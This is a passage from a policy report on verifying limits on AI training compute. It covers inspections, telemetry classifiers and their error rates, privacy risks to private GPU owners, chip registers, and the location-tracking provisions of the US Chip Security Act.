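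An authority could accept a lower chance of catching violations, as tax offices do when they audit a small share of returns. A 10 percent chance of catching a training run of 10^22 FLOP would take about 3.5 million inspections a year, or roughly one for every three chips. This is far more practical, but a large share of owners would still face an inspection every year.

Including gaming cards would raise the number of inspections again. A card with a third of an H100's speed needs fewer inspections, because a cheater would have to use more cards or run them for longer. But if there were 100 million such cards, the formula would give about 255 million inspections a year at the original 90 percent. Random inspection works for large runs because they leave evidence on thousands of chips. A run on personal hardware may leave evidence on only one machine, so inspectors would have to search almost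 everyone to find it reliably.

Later researchers have also avoided small machines. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. They warn that checking smaller activities could mean intruding on consumer hardware, and that random sampling may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend concentrating on frontier developers and warn that careless use of monitoring hardware could give governments a new means of surveillance.

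### Small runs and other work on monitored chips

Leaving ordinary computers out of the system doesn't help people who do small jobs on monitored chips, such as a student using a university's H100s. An inspector can't tell from one chip's share of the weights whether it came from an afternoon of fine-tuning or a three-month run. The owner therefore needs a matching transcript for every snapshot on an inspected chip, however small the run was.

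At Shavit's rate, a one-day job on one chip has about a 10 percent chance of leaving a snapshot. But nobody can know beforehand which jobs will leave one, so the student would have to record every job from the start. She would also have to make her training repeatable, which Shavit calls a "nontrivial technical challenge". A company can assign engineers to this, but it could take a student longer than the experiment itself. Shavit recognizes the problem and calls for research into ways of proving that a chip took part only in a short run.

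Since the firmware can't reliably distinguish AI training from other work, Shavit would let owners run some chips without the logging firmware. Shavit also considers it desirable to exempt chips for education and small-scale research, where the cost of compliance would be prohibitive. Individuals who buy datacenter chips could be exempt too, as long as they hold only a small fraction of the total.

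It would be hard to keep these exemptions generous. Exempting 1 percent of 10 million H100s would leave 100,000 unmonitored. Someone who gathered those chips and ran them at full speed could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a month, more than twice California's threshold for a frontier model. Shavit suggests that governments use their leverage to get owners to put a growing fraction of their chips under monitoring, so small users can't count on the exemption lasting.

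A better way of recognizing AI training could remove the need for exemptions. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, try to recognize it from readings such as power and memory use. Shavit instead proposes that every chip save occasional snapshots of its memory and code, whatever it is running, and that inspectors later work out which snapshots came from training. These might capture part of a climate model on a datacenter chip, but on a personal computer they could capture private work unrelated to AI. Even if only a hash of a snapshot left the machine, the owner might have to reveal the contents to prove their innocence.

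### Confidential checks since 2023

Researchers have since worked on most parts of the design, but they disagree about how far to trust the chip. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated Shavit's weight logging as moderately feasible and one to five years away, and described it as probably worth trying even on existing chips. Baker and colleagues are more doubtful, because individual researchers on low budgets have broken the hardware security of leading companies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, so a serious one could mean replacing millions of chips.

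Other designs put the monitoring equipment outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching devices to a computing cluster's cables to hash everything that goes in or out. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, working draft from MIRI) adds a sealed room inside the owner's facility. Inspectors would pick hashes at random, and the owner would feed the matching data into the room. Each side's own computers would re-run the work there and compare results, without the confidential data leaving the building.

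This arrangement suits rival governments that don't trust each other's chips, but it depends on physical security. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of who enters the datacenter and which devices they touch, along with sensors that detect suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. A datacenter operator already has guards and cameras. In a private home, these measures would reveal far more about the owner than a log of hashes would.

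Zero-knowledge proofs would make the sealed room unnecessary, because they let an owner prove mathematically that a computation followed certain rules without revealing the private data that went into it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes that the trainer publish such a proof along with hashes of the dataset, the starting model and the result. Shavit thought the technique too inefficient for training large models, and it remains slow. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving a single fine-tuning step on a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on a datacenter GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

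A hobbyist's fine-tuning job of 1,000 steps that took a few minutes on such a GPU would need roughly 34 to 69 hours of proving. Memory is also a problem. Xia and colleagues found that the proof for a model with 13 billion parameters didn't fit on a 40-gigabyte GPU and needed one with 80 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary gaming card has. Checking the proof takes seconds at most, so small owners would carry nearly all of the burden of proving that they had done nothing wrong.

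Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, think a different design could make such proofs affordable. They estimate that it would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a very large training run, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. They also list thirteen open problems. Their method relies on observing training traffic between servers, so it would offer little to someone who trains on a single computer.

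The closest thing to a working transcript check comes from research on scientific honesty. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) present software meant to let researchers prove what data went into a model. It computes a compact fingerprint of the weights at every training step, adds it to a signed record, and replays a random sample of steps to check that they match. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, some of which are small enough to train on desktop machines. In their main tests, it made training at most 19 percent slower and used at most 11 percent more memory.

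By replaying only 1 percent of training steps, Liu and Sharma could detect almost every attempt to add enough undeclared data to corrupt a model. Smaller violations are harder to catch. If replay were the only safeguard, someone who made 100 improper steps would escape detection about 37 percent of the time, and someone who made 460 would escape about 1 percent of the time. The practical version also relies on a sealed program on the trainer's own machine, which it assumes the trainer can't alter or imitate. The record covers only the runs that a trainer chooses to submit, so it can't show that the same person did no other training.

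*OVIG*, a 2026 scheme for paid training services, also replays random parts of a run and pays the provider only if every part passes. But the customer has to publish the starting model and the dataset, so it gives little privacy to anyone with personal data. A more promising idea for small users is to prove only that no frontier training took place. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a test that inference should pass and frontier training should fail, without making developers reveal confidential information. If small training runs could also pass, small users might not have to keep a transcript of each one.

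No government is known to use any of these methods to enforce rules on training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that there was still no technical way to check developers' claims about their training runs. Baker and colleagues cite a pilot that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined as an example of confidential computing in practice, but the pilot tested a model's safety and did not check how the model had been trained. Liu and Sharma have opened a public leaderboard where researchers can voluntarily submit certified training runs.

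## Detecting training from power, memory and activity readings

A less intrusive approach than Shavit's snapshots is to infer what a chip is doing from telemetry, which means readings of physical activity such as power draw, temperature and memory use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists this approach alongside letting inspectors read the owner's code, which needs little new technology but raises privacy concerns. With telemetry, inspectors don't see the code, so the approach works only if they can recognize training from the readings alone.

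### Why training leaves a signature

Each training step has three parts. The forward pass produces an output, the backward pass works back from the error to calculate how each parameter should change, and the optimizer update makes the changes. Inference uses only the forward pass.

The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because at each layer the chip has to calculate how the error depends on both the layer's weights and its inputs. A training step, which includes both passes, so takes about three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass alone. Rahman and Tajdari argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training therefore takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text, and that nobody can remove this difference without giving up the step that changes the weights.

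Total energy use can't distinguish training from inference, because a chip can use as much energy by running inference for three times as long. Changes in power from moment to moment are more useful. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, a datacenter chip, and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier, a program that sorts recordings into categories, distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. Memory speed probably limits this phase more than arithmetic does, so the chip's power draw drops briefly before the next step.

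A single measurement can make other work look like training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100 and found that 35 percent had the same ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic as training. They concluded that a classifier has to follow the readings over time.

### A classifier that uses nine readings

Rahman and Tajdari use nine readings that Nvidia's management software already provides: how busy the processor is, how busy the memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which data enters and leaves the card. They take each reading once a second. Collecting the readings doesn't measurably slow the card or involve looking at any code, weights or training data.

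The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including a laptop with an RTX 4050 and a desktop with an RTX 5080. Of these, 867 trained a model and 352 performed inference. The other 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, video processing and idling. They cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classified each window.

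The classifier classified 98.2 percent of the windows correctly. It identified 98.9 percent of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others as training (its false-positive rate). Accuracy was almost as high with five-second windows, at 98.15 percent. It falls when someone disguises training as other work.

Two months before these error rates appeared, Ansari (2026) noted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. Ansari rated workload classification as ready for use only where the operator cooperates.

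Results for consumer cards depended on the classifier's training data. When trained on a single consumer card, the classifier often mislabeled more than half of the windows from a datacenter chip. Accuracy always exceeded 90 percent between datacenter chips, but was lower from datacenter chips to consumer cards and from one consumer card to another. However, when the classifier was trained on eight of the nine GPU models and tested on the ninth, it labeled every window correctly for each of the three RTX cards. An authority with data from many kinds of GPU could therefore probably use one classifier on home machines too.

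It is less clear how the classifier would handle home use. Rahman and Tajdari don't list video games among their workloads, though games are the most demanding work many private GPUs ever do. When they left one type of undisguised work out of the training data, the classifier averaged 97.6 percent accuracy on that type, but a game may differ more from the listed workloads than those workloads differ from each other.

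Some graphics software trains models itself. *Real-time Neural Radiance Caching for Path Tracing* (Müller, Rousselle and colleagues, 2021) describes a renderer that trains a small neural network while it draws a scene, which adds about 2.6 milliseconds to each full HD frame. A game that used this method would be training a model under MIRI's broad definition, so flagging it would be technically correct but of no use to a regulator.

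Rahman and Tajdari note that governance proposals generally leave out consumer hardware, and say they included it only to see whether the classifier worked on different machines. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a monitoring scheme could exempt gaming GPUs as a first step towards protecting privacy.

### Readings that the owner can't forge

The readings are evidence only if the owner can't fake them. Anyone who controls a computer's software can invent numbers or replay an old recording. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that the monitor reads the counters through a path the owner can't tamper with, that the chip signs the readings before sending them, and that the computer proves it is running the genuine monitoring program.

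*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing hardware lacks these safeguards. According to the paper, even the H100 has no sealed log of its use, and someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. In a home, that person is usually the owner. Trustworthy telemetry would require the owner to give up control over part of the machine, even if the readings revealed very little.

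Monfared and colleagues explore a way to check whether a GPU is busy without relying on the chip's own counters. An outside party sends the GPU a series of puzzles and times the answers, which come back late if the GPU is doing something else. Some puzzles use considerable power. On a home computer, they would also compete with the owner's work, and the computer would have to stay online to answer them. Late answers would suggest that the GPU was busy, but they wouldn't show whether it was training a model.

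An external probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's does not rely on the owner's software, but someone has to attach it. They expect it to need physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site, which a datacenter could accommodate much more easily than a household.

A power meter on the whole building may be enough to detect AI training in a datacenter. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter and detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Their method tracks the rhythm of training steps in the building's power draw, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second. It involves no private machines and wouldn't help much in finding them, because small installations have no distinctive power signature from the outside, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey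 of enforcement methods.

### How many flags would be right

Suppose that an authority applied the classifier to 10 million private GPUs, and that 1 percent of them were training a model at the time. Using the rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured:

True flags: 100,000 × 0.989 = 98,900

False flags: 9,900,000 × 0.0306 = 302,940

Share of flags that are right: 98,900 ÷ (98,900 + 302,940) = 24.6 percent

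Three out of four flagged owners would not be training a model. In the researchers' tests, 97.4 percent of flags were correct, but 62 percent of the runs were training runs. Training is presumably much rarer on private GPUs, so the many GPUs that aren't training would produce more flags than the few that are. The table shows how the result changes with the share of GPUs that are training.

| Share of 10 million GPUs training | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
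|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 989,000 | 275,400 | 78% |
| 1% | 98,900 | 302,940 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 9,890 | 305,694 | 3% |

If 1 percent of GPUs are training, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11 percent, with no loss of recall, for nine out of ten flags to be right. The authority could lower the rate by requiring a higher probability from the classifier before flagging a machine, but it would then miss more training.

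These figures are for a single 30-second window, and a day has 2,880 such windows. At a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent, a GPU that ran all day and never trained a model would be falsely flagged 88 times on average. The authority could act only on flags that persisted for hours. This would remove errors that occur by chance, but some programs probably resemble training whenever they run, and their users would still be flagged.

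A correct flag also doesn't show how large the training run is. A gaming card with a third of an H100's speed, running at half its rated speed, performs about 10^16 FLOP in 30 seconds. That is a millionth of the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would require a report. A student who spends an evening fine-tuning a small model would produce the same flag as someone starting a year-long run. Almost all of the 98,900 true flags would therefore be for training that is lawful even under MIRI's strict draft.

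To estimate the size of a run, the authority would have to add up the flagged time over weeks or months and multiply it by the card's speed. This would clear most hobbyists, whose totals would be far below the reporting threshold, but it would require monitoring each machine for much longer.

### What the readings reveal about the owner

Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because it doesn't access the model's weights, training data or hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers). The readings do reveal less than a weight snapshot would. But Rahman and Tajdari tested only whether the readings could identify training, and other researchers have learned much more from similar readings.

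At the simplest level, a second-by-second record of power and activity shows when somebody starts, pauses and ends a session on the computer. Over several weeks, it could suggest when the owner works, sleeps and goes on holiday. Courts have considered similar inferences in cases about thermal imaging and smart meters.

Power use can also be measured from outside the computer. Rahman and Tajdari plugged their desktop, which had an RTX 5080 graphics card, into a household smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the card's own. During ordinary workloads, the power drawn from the wall rose by about 0.97 watts for every additional watt the card reported. Readings from a whole-house meter would be harder to interpret because they include other appliances.

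GPU readings can also reveal what somebody is doing. Son, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Side-channel Inference of User Activities in AR/VR Using GPU Profiling*, took readings once a second from Meta's virtual-reality headsets. They identified which of 100 apps was running with more than 99 percent accuracy. They also identified which product was on display in a shopping app and how many people were in a virtual meeting, both with more than 98 percent accuracy. When volunteers used a real app to choose virtual objects, accuracy was up to 88 percent.

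Son and colleagues used up to 30 readings, some of which measured the textures and shapes on the screen, so the nine readings may reveal less. Still, their results show that taking readings only once a second is not enough to protect privacy when the readings are so detailed.

Other work on GPU readings has uncovered still more personal details. *EyeSpy* (2026), a study of how headset software can reveal where a user is looking, summarizes earlier experiments that identified the websites people visited, what they did there and the timing of their keystrokes in password fields. Those experiments needed frequent readings. Son and colleagues report that the accuracy of identifying websites fell below 40 percent at two readings a second, so a slow rate offers some protection on a desktop computer. But the monitoring authority would choose the rate, and Rahman and Tajdari recommend testing whether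 more frequent readings would improve their classifier. Improving the detection of training could therefore also reveal more about everything else people do on their computers.

Power and temperature can also reveal a model's structure, which Rahman and Tajdari say their method doesn't access. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recorded both about seven times a second for two minutes while a GPU ran inference. They used the recordings to identify which of four families a language model belonged to, with an average accuracy of 89 percent. Within two of the families, they correctly identified the number of layers or attention heads every time. They didn't need administrator access, and their first experiments used an ordinary laptop GPU.

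The test was easier than identifying an arbitrary model on somebody's computer because the researchers chose from a short list of known models and let the GPU cool between recordings. The method still worked when other programs were running. Nvidia told the researchers that users should disable telemetry in more security-sensitive settings, which they could not do under a rule that required it.

A company could also use the information for its own purposes. O'Gara and colleagues note that Nvidia might benefit from knowing when customers link large numbers of gaming cards for AI training, which breaches its terms of service. Readings collected for safety could help a manufacturer stop people from using cheaper cards in place of expensive ones.

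### Sending less information

NVIDIA already offers a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, in which a program on the customer's machine sends data on GPU power, temperature and performance to NVIDIA's cloud. Customers choose whether to install the program and can inspect its source code. The service covers only datacenter hardware, but it shows that continuous collection is practical.

A more private design would classify the readings inside the computer and send only the result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes AI hardware that checks its own use against a set of rules. The device could report to an outsider that it had always complied with the rules up to a certain date, without sharing anything else. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes a separate processor that does the checking and a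 secure enclosure that protects it from tampering.

If a home graphics card worked this way, the authority wouldn't learn when the owner played games or which model she ran. But her computer would contain a sealed device that reported on her and that she couldn't inspect or change. O'Gara and colleagues expect the public to be suspicious of anything similar to the Clipper chip, a 1990s device from the US National Security Agency with a built-in way for officials to listen to calls. The chip was never widely used, partly because of privacy concerns.

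Since five-second windows are nearly as accurate as longer ones, the card could also classify each window, delete the readings soon afterwards and keep only a running total of training time. That total would give a rough upper limit on the size of any run without keeping a detailed record of the owner's activities. But an owner whose game was mistaken for training would have no readings to show the mistake. Letting owners keep a private copy would solve this, provided that nobody could force them to hand it over.

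Another approach combines the readings of many owners so that nobody sees an individual's. *Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* (McDougall, Davies and colleagues, 2025) describes Penrose, a system designed to show chip designers how people use GPUs in practice. Participation is voluntary. Each computer occasionally measures a small part of what its GPU is doing, sorts the measurements into a histogram, encrypts the counts and sends them through an anonymity network such as Tor, which hides the sender's internet address.

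A first server adds up the encrypted counts without being able to read them, and a second server, run by the chip designer, decrypts only the totals. This works because of a property of the encryption method, known as Paillier encryption. To encrypt a count a, the computer calculates:

Enc(a) = g^a × r^n mod n²

Here g and n are public numbers, r is a new random number for each message, and "mod n²" means taking the remainder after dividing by n². Multiplying two encrypted counts gives:

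Enc(a) × Enc(b) = g^(a+b) × (r₁ × r₂)^n mod n² = Enc(a + b)

The first server can therefore multiply an encrypted 3 by an encrypted 5 to get an encrypted 8, without learning any of the three numbers. In a simulation of 100,000 GPUs, Penrose covered more than 99 percent of the applications within eight hours and slowed the machines by an average of 0.045 percent. One server costing about $6,000 a year could handle all the data.

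The protection depends on two organizations following the rules and not sharing information with each other. If one government controlled both servers, it could decrypt individual contributions, although the anonymity network would still help hide who sent them. Penrose doesn't stop participants from submitting false data, though McDougall and colleagues suggest ways to add checks.

A similar system could add up training hours instead of performance measurements. A government could use the total to estimate how much training takes place on volunteers' private GPUs, which would help it set a threshold, but it couldn't use the total to find out whose GPU had exceeded that threshold.

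## Registers of owners, sales records and location checks

Random chip inspections and flags from graphics cards both require a register of owners. Inspectors need a list to pick chips from, and a flag is of little use until the authority knows whose card it came from. Manufacturers and exporters already hold much of this information for datacenter chips, but nobody holds it for personal hardware. Collecting it would affect many people who never train an AI model.

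### A directory that starts at the factory

Shavit would begin at the factories because few can make advanced chips. Inspectors could work out a plant's total output by monitoring its production lines, for instance with continuous video of the most important machines. Governments could spot new plants by tracking sales of lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto silicon.

A factory makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that other firms cut up and package. Cutting and packaging are spread across more firms than chipmaking is, so Shavit wants a chain of custody, a record of who holds the wafers and chips at each step. If any go missing, the last recorded holder is responsible. When a finished chip reaches its final owner, the directory links the chip's unique ID to that owner. A group of governments would probably have to run the directory together, since no single country could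 follow the whole supply chain.

Owners would then have to update the entry when they resold or damaged a chip. An owner could hide chips by claiming to have lost them, so Shavit suggests investigating whenever one owner reports a large number as lost or destroyed beyond recognition. The random inspections would also serve as a check on the directory.

The directory would be incomplete from the start. Shavit notes that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and that governments might not be able to find them all. Scher and colleagues would look for existing chips using mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and domestic police. This search would be much more intrusive than recording new sales, because the authorities would begin without knowing whom to ask.

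### What a second-hand buyer would face

Shavit's directory leaves out gaming cards, so someone who buys a used one has nothing to report. The directory could affect someone who buys a used datacenter chip, such as an old A100 from a university. The university would have to report the sale. The buyer might qualify for Shavit's exemption for individuals, but only while individuals own a small fraction of all such chips.

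No buyer can tell how close that fraction is to the limit, and neither can the authority unless it counts sales to individuals. It may therefore need some record of exempt buyers just to run the exemption. Shavit also doesn't say what happens when an exempt owner later sells the chip to a company. Presumably the company would have to enter it in the directory again, and an inspector might want to know where it had been in the meantime.

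MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, has a softer rule for chips outside the clusters it covers. Governments would make "reasonable" efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but owners would have no general duty to register. A top gaming card has a third of an H100's speed, so three cards equal one H100-equivalent and four equal 1.3. If the treaty's final definition of an AI chip included gaming cards, a shop that sold four to one customer might have to record the sale. A used H100 is exactly at the threshold, and a newer datacenter chip with 2.3 times its speed is over it.

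The rule's effect depends largely on what a government considers reasonable. One government might ask large retailers for monthly totals, while another might require identification from everyone who buys several cards. Someone could also avoid the rule by buying cards one at a time from different sellers on an auction site, since no single sale would reach the threshold. To prevent this, the authorities would have to link purchases by the same person, which would amount to a register of buyers.

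A register of small owners would also go out of date quickly. Suppose it covered 10 million gaming cards, owners sold a fifth of them each year, and one sale in ten went unreported:

10,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 200,000 new errors a year

After five years, the register could list up to a million cards under the names of people who no longer had them. An inspector would write to the last registered owner, who would have to prove a sale made years earlier, perhaps for cash and without the invoice that a datacenter operator would have.

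### The Chip Security Act

The American proposal closest to a chip register is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop the smuggling of restricted chips into China, not to find training runs. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster as the bill's leaders in the House and Republican Tom Cotton as its lead sponsor in the Senate.

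The bill has become more flexible since it was introduced in the US House of Representatives in May 2025. The original version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Huizenga's August 2025 draft, an early attempt to attach the measure to a defense bill, allowed a year (US House of Representatives, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026, and in June Huizenga proposed another version for the next defense bill.

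That June text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would still give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on chips sent abroad. But a location signal is now only one option, alongside regular audits where the chips are installed, regular statements from a trusted company that it can account for all its chips, and anything else that Commerce finds convincing. Commerce could vary the requirement by region and company.

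ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* predicts that location verification would be the main method in practice. GeoComply has a commercial interest in that outcome, but the prediction is plausible because checking a signal costs much less than sending an auditor.

The June amendment would also let Commerce keep a record of covered chips, including each chip's location and current end-user. Commerce could require anyone who designs, makes, sells or distributes an exported chip to supply this information. For exports, the record would be much like Shavit's directory, except that Commerce would not have to create it.

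Rehman (2026), a blogger who wants AI development paused and disclaims any legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty on AI. A register that Congress created to catch smugglers could therefore become useful for monitoring training. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, because periodic inspections would give dishonest owners time to move chips before the auditors came.

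The amendment says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, to demand physical changes to hardware for location checks, or to apply any of the rules to chips in the United States. This is weaker than a ban, because Commerce may still be free to do these things under another law. But the main requirement applies only to chips that someone exports or transfers abroad, so Commerce would need a different legal basis to track a computer in Ohio.

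The bill's prospects improved during 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), a news item on the senator's website, reported that the Senate's defense bill would probably include the Chip Security Act and two other measures on chips for China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the last committee chair whose consent the sponsors needed agreed on 3 December.

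Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported the same day, in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within the week. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the tracking requirements are likely to become law in some form. They had not become law as of 8 December 2026, and their wording may differ from the June amendment.

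### Whether the bill covers gaming cards

The bill identifies chips by their Export Control Classification Number, a code that determines which export rules apply to a product. In October 2022, Commerce created numbers 3A090, for advanced computing chips, and 4A090, for computers and circuit boards built around them (Federal Register, 2023). Some numbers ending in ".z" cover similar products that Commerce would otherwise classify under another heading, for example because they include encryption.

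When the bill was first introduced in the US Congress, it defined covered products by these numbers and included 3A090. The export rules already restrict the RTX 4090, a graphics card used for gaming, so the original bill would probably have required location verification on exported RTX 4090s, including one sold to a gamer in London.

The June amendment keeps the classification numbers but excludes products that companies don't design or market for datacenters. It also requires Commerce to revise the definition regularly so that it covers only datacenter products. Under this version, even the fastest gaming card would be exempt anywhere in the world. Since the exemption depends on marketing, it would also cover gaming cards that a smuggler stockpiles in a warehouse.

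The amendment could still apply to a private person who owns a datacenter chip abroad. It covers "in-country" transfers, which in American export law include a change of end-user within the same foreign country. If a university in Munich sold an old H100 to a local hobbyist, the sale might count as one. The hobbyist might then need an approved mechanism on the chip and appear in Commerce's record as its end-user. Commerce could waive the requirements only on grounds of competitiveness and national security, and the amendment has no separate exemption for individuals or small quantities.

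The table shows how the three schemes would treat some purchases by a private buyer, assuming that MIRI's rule would count gaming cards as AI chips.

| Second-hand purchase | Shavit's directory | MIRI's rule for loose chips | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One top gaming card | Not covered | Below the line | Not covered |
| Four top gaming cards from one shop | Not covered | Government may monitor the sale | Not covered |
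| One H100, bought in Ohio | Covered unless the buyer is exempt | On the line, not above it | Not covered inside the US |
| One H100, bought in Munich | Covered unless the buyer is exempt | On the line, not above it | May need a security mechanism and a record |

### Finding a chip by signal delay

Satellite positioning works badly indoors, and an owner can fake the reading. The June amendment therefore describes a check based on a "ping", a short message one computer sends another to time the reply. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and returns the signed number. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay shows the farthest it could be from the server.

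Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, and the message has to go both ways. If t is the delay and p is the time the chip takes to sign the reply, the greatest possible distance is:

d = 200 km per millisecond × (t − p) ÷ 2

A reply that takes 5 milliseconds, not counting the signing, must come from within 500 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, this rules out Shenzhen in southern China, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, or more than 17 milliseconds even if the signal went through the air at the speed of light.

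Someone hiding a chip can delay its answer but can't make the answer arrive sooner than physics allows. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, since a late reply might come from China or just from a slow connection in Malaysia. The method also fails if a smuggler extracts the secret key, because a small device in Singapore could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

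Internet cables rarely run in straight lines, and the equipment along the way adds delay. With several servers nearby, the method should usually show which part of the world a chip is in, but it can't identify the street. Home connections make it even less precise. If a household's broadband brings the total delay to 20 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 2,000 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers 12.6 million square kilometres, more than the area of Europe.

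The delay alone, then, reveals very little about a home user. The internet address attached to the reply reveals more, because it often gives away the user's city and the internet provider can match it to a household. Since the chip signs every reply with the same key, the server could link all of those addresses to one piece of hardware. A monthly check would show when the owner moved house or took a laptop abroad, and an hourly check would also show when the computer was on.

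An authority that only wanted to prevent smuggling wouldn't need this information. The server could check the delay, record that the chip was not in a forbidden country, and delete the address. This would satisfy the June amendment's main requirement, to verify whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip. But the optional record of locations and end-users would give Commerce a reason to keep the details that the server could have deleted.

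Honest owners could fail the check too. An offline computer can't respond to it, and a connection through a distant satellite or a privacy service such as a VPN adds delay. Under the amendment, Commerce could require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. The reports would also cover signs of tampering. A datacenter can keep a machine connected to pass the check, but someone who works offline for privacy would have to stop doing so.

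### Nvidia's objections and the supporters' replies

Nvidia has to satisfy both the American and Chinese governments, which have opposite worries about its chips. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain possible backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to get into a device) in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any backdoors.

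A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its GPUs had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a built-in means of outside control would give hackers and hostile governments a target. He distinguished such features from optional software that the user controls, like a service for finding a lost phone.

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional location software that customers could install to keep track of their own chips, beginning with the Blackwell generation of datacenter products. The software estimates location partly from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia said its GPUs still had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

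The software weakens the claim that location checks are impossible, but an optional check won't stop smuggling, because smugglers can decline to install it. A compulsory check would have to keep working against the owner's wishes, so it would no longer be the user-controlled software that Reber found acceptable. It would still be much less powerful than a kill switch, since it could report on a chip but not disable it.

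The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Foster disputed this, saying that Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do the tracking. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to reporters' questions about it. Foster's account is consistent with the software Nvidia already offers, but it doesn't show how well a location check would resist a determined smuggler.

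Supporters answer the complaint about kill switches by noting that, by June, the text stated that the measure doesn't direct Commerce to require one. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would require about $12 million in federal spending through 2031. That figure doesn't include the cost to companies.

The bill's supporters also argue that tracking would help American business. In a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huizenga said that the bill had benefited from industry feedback and that it supported the Trump administration's AI plan. The chair of the House's committee on China said the bill would protect American jobs and make chips harder to steal. Under the June amendment, the Commerce Department would also consider whether to relax export limits on chips with the new mechanisms, so a company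 that accepted tracking might be able to sell to more countries.

None of this persuaded Beijing, which condemned the move to add the three chip bills to the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Foreign customers have a more practical concern, because they would be buying hardware that reports to a company or government in another country. The supporters' case is stronger for private owners in the United States, because the June text exempts gaming cards and any chip that stays in the country, though Congress could later remove those exemptions.

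### Rented computers

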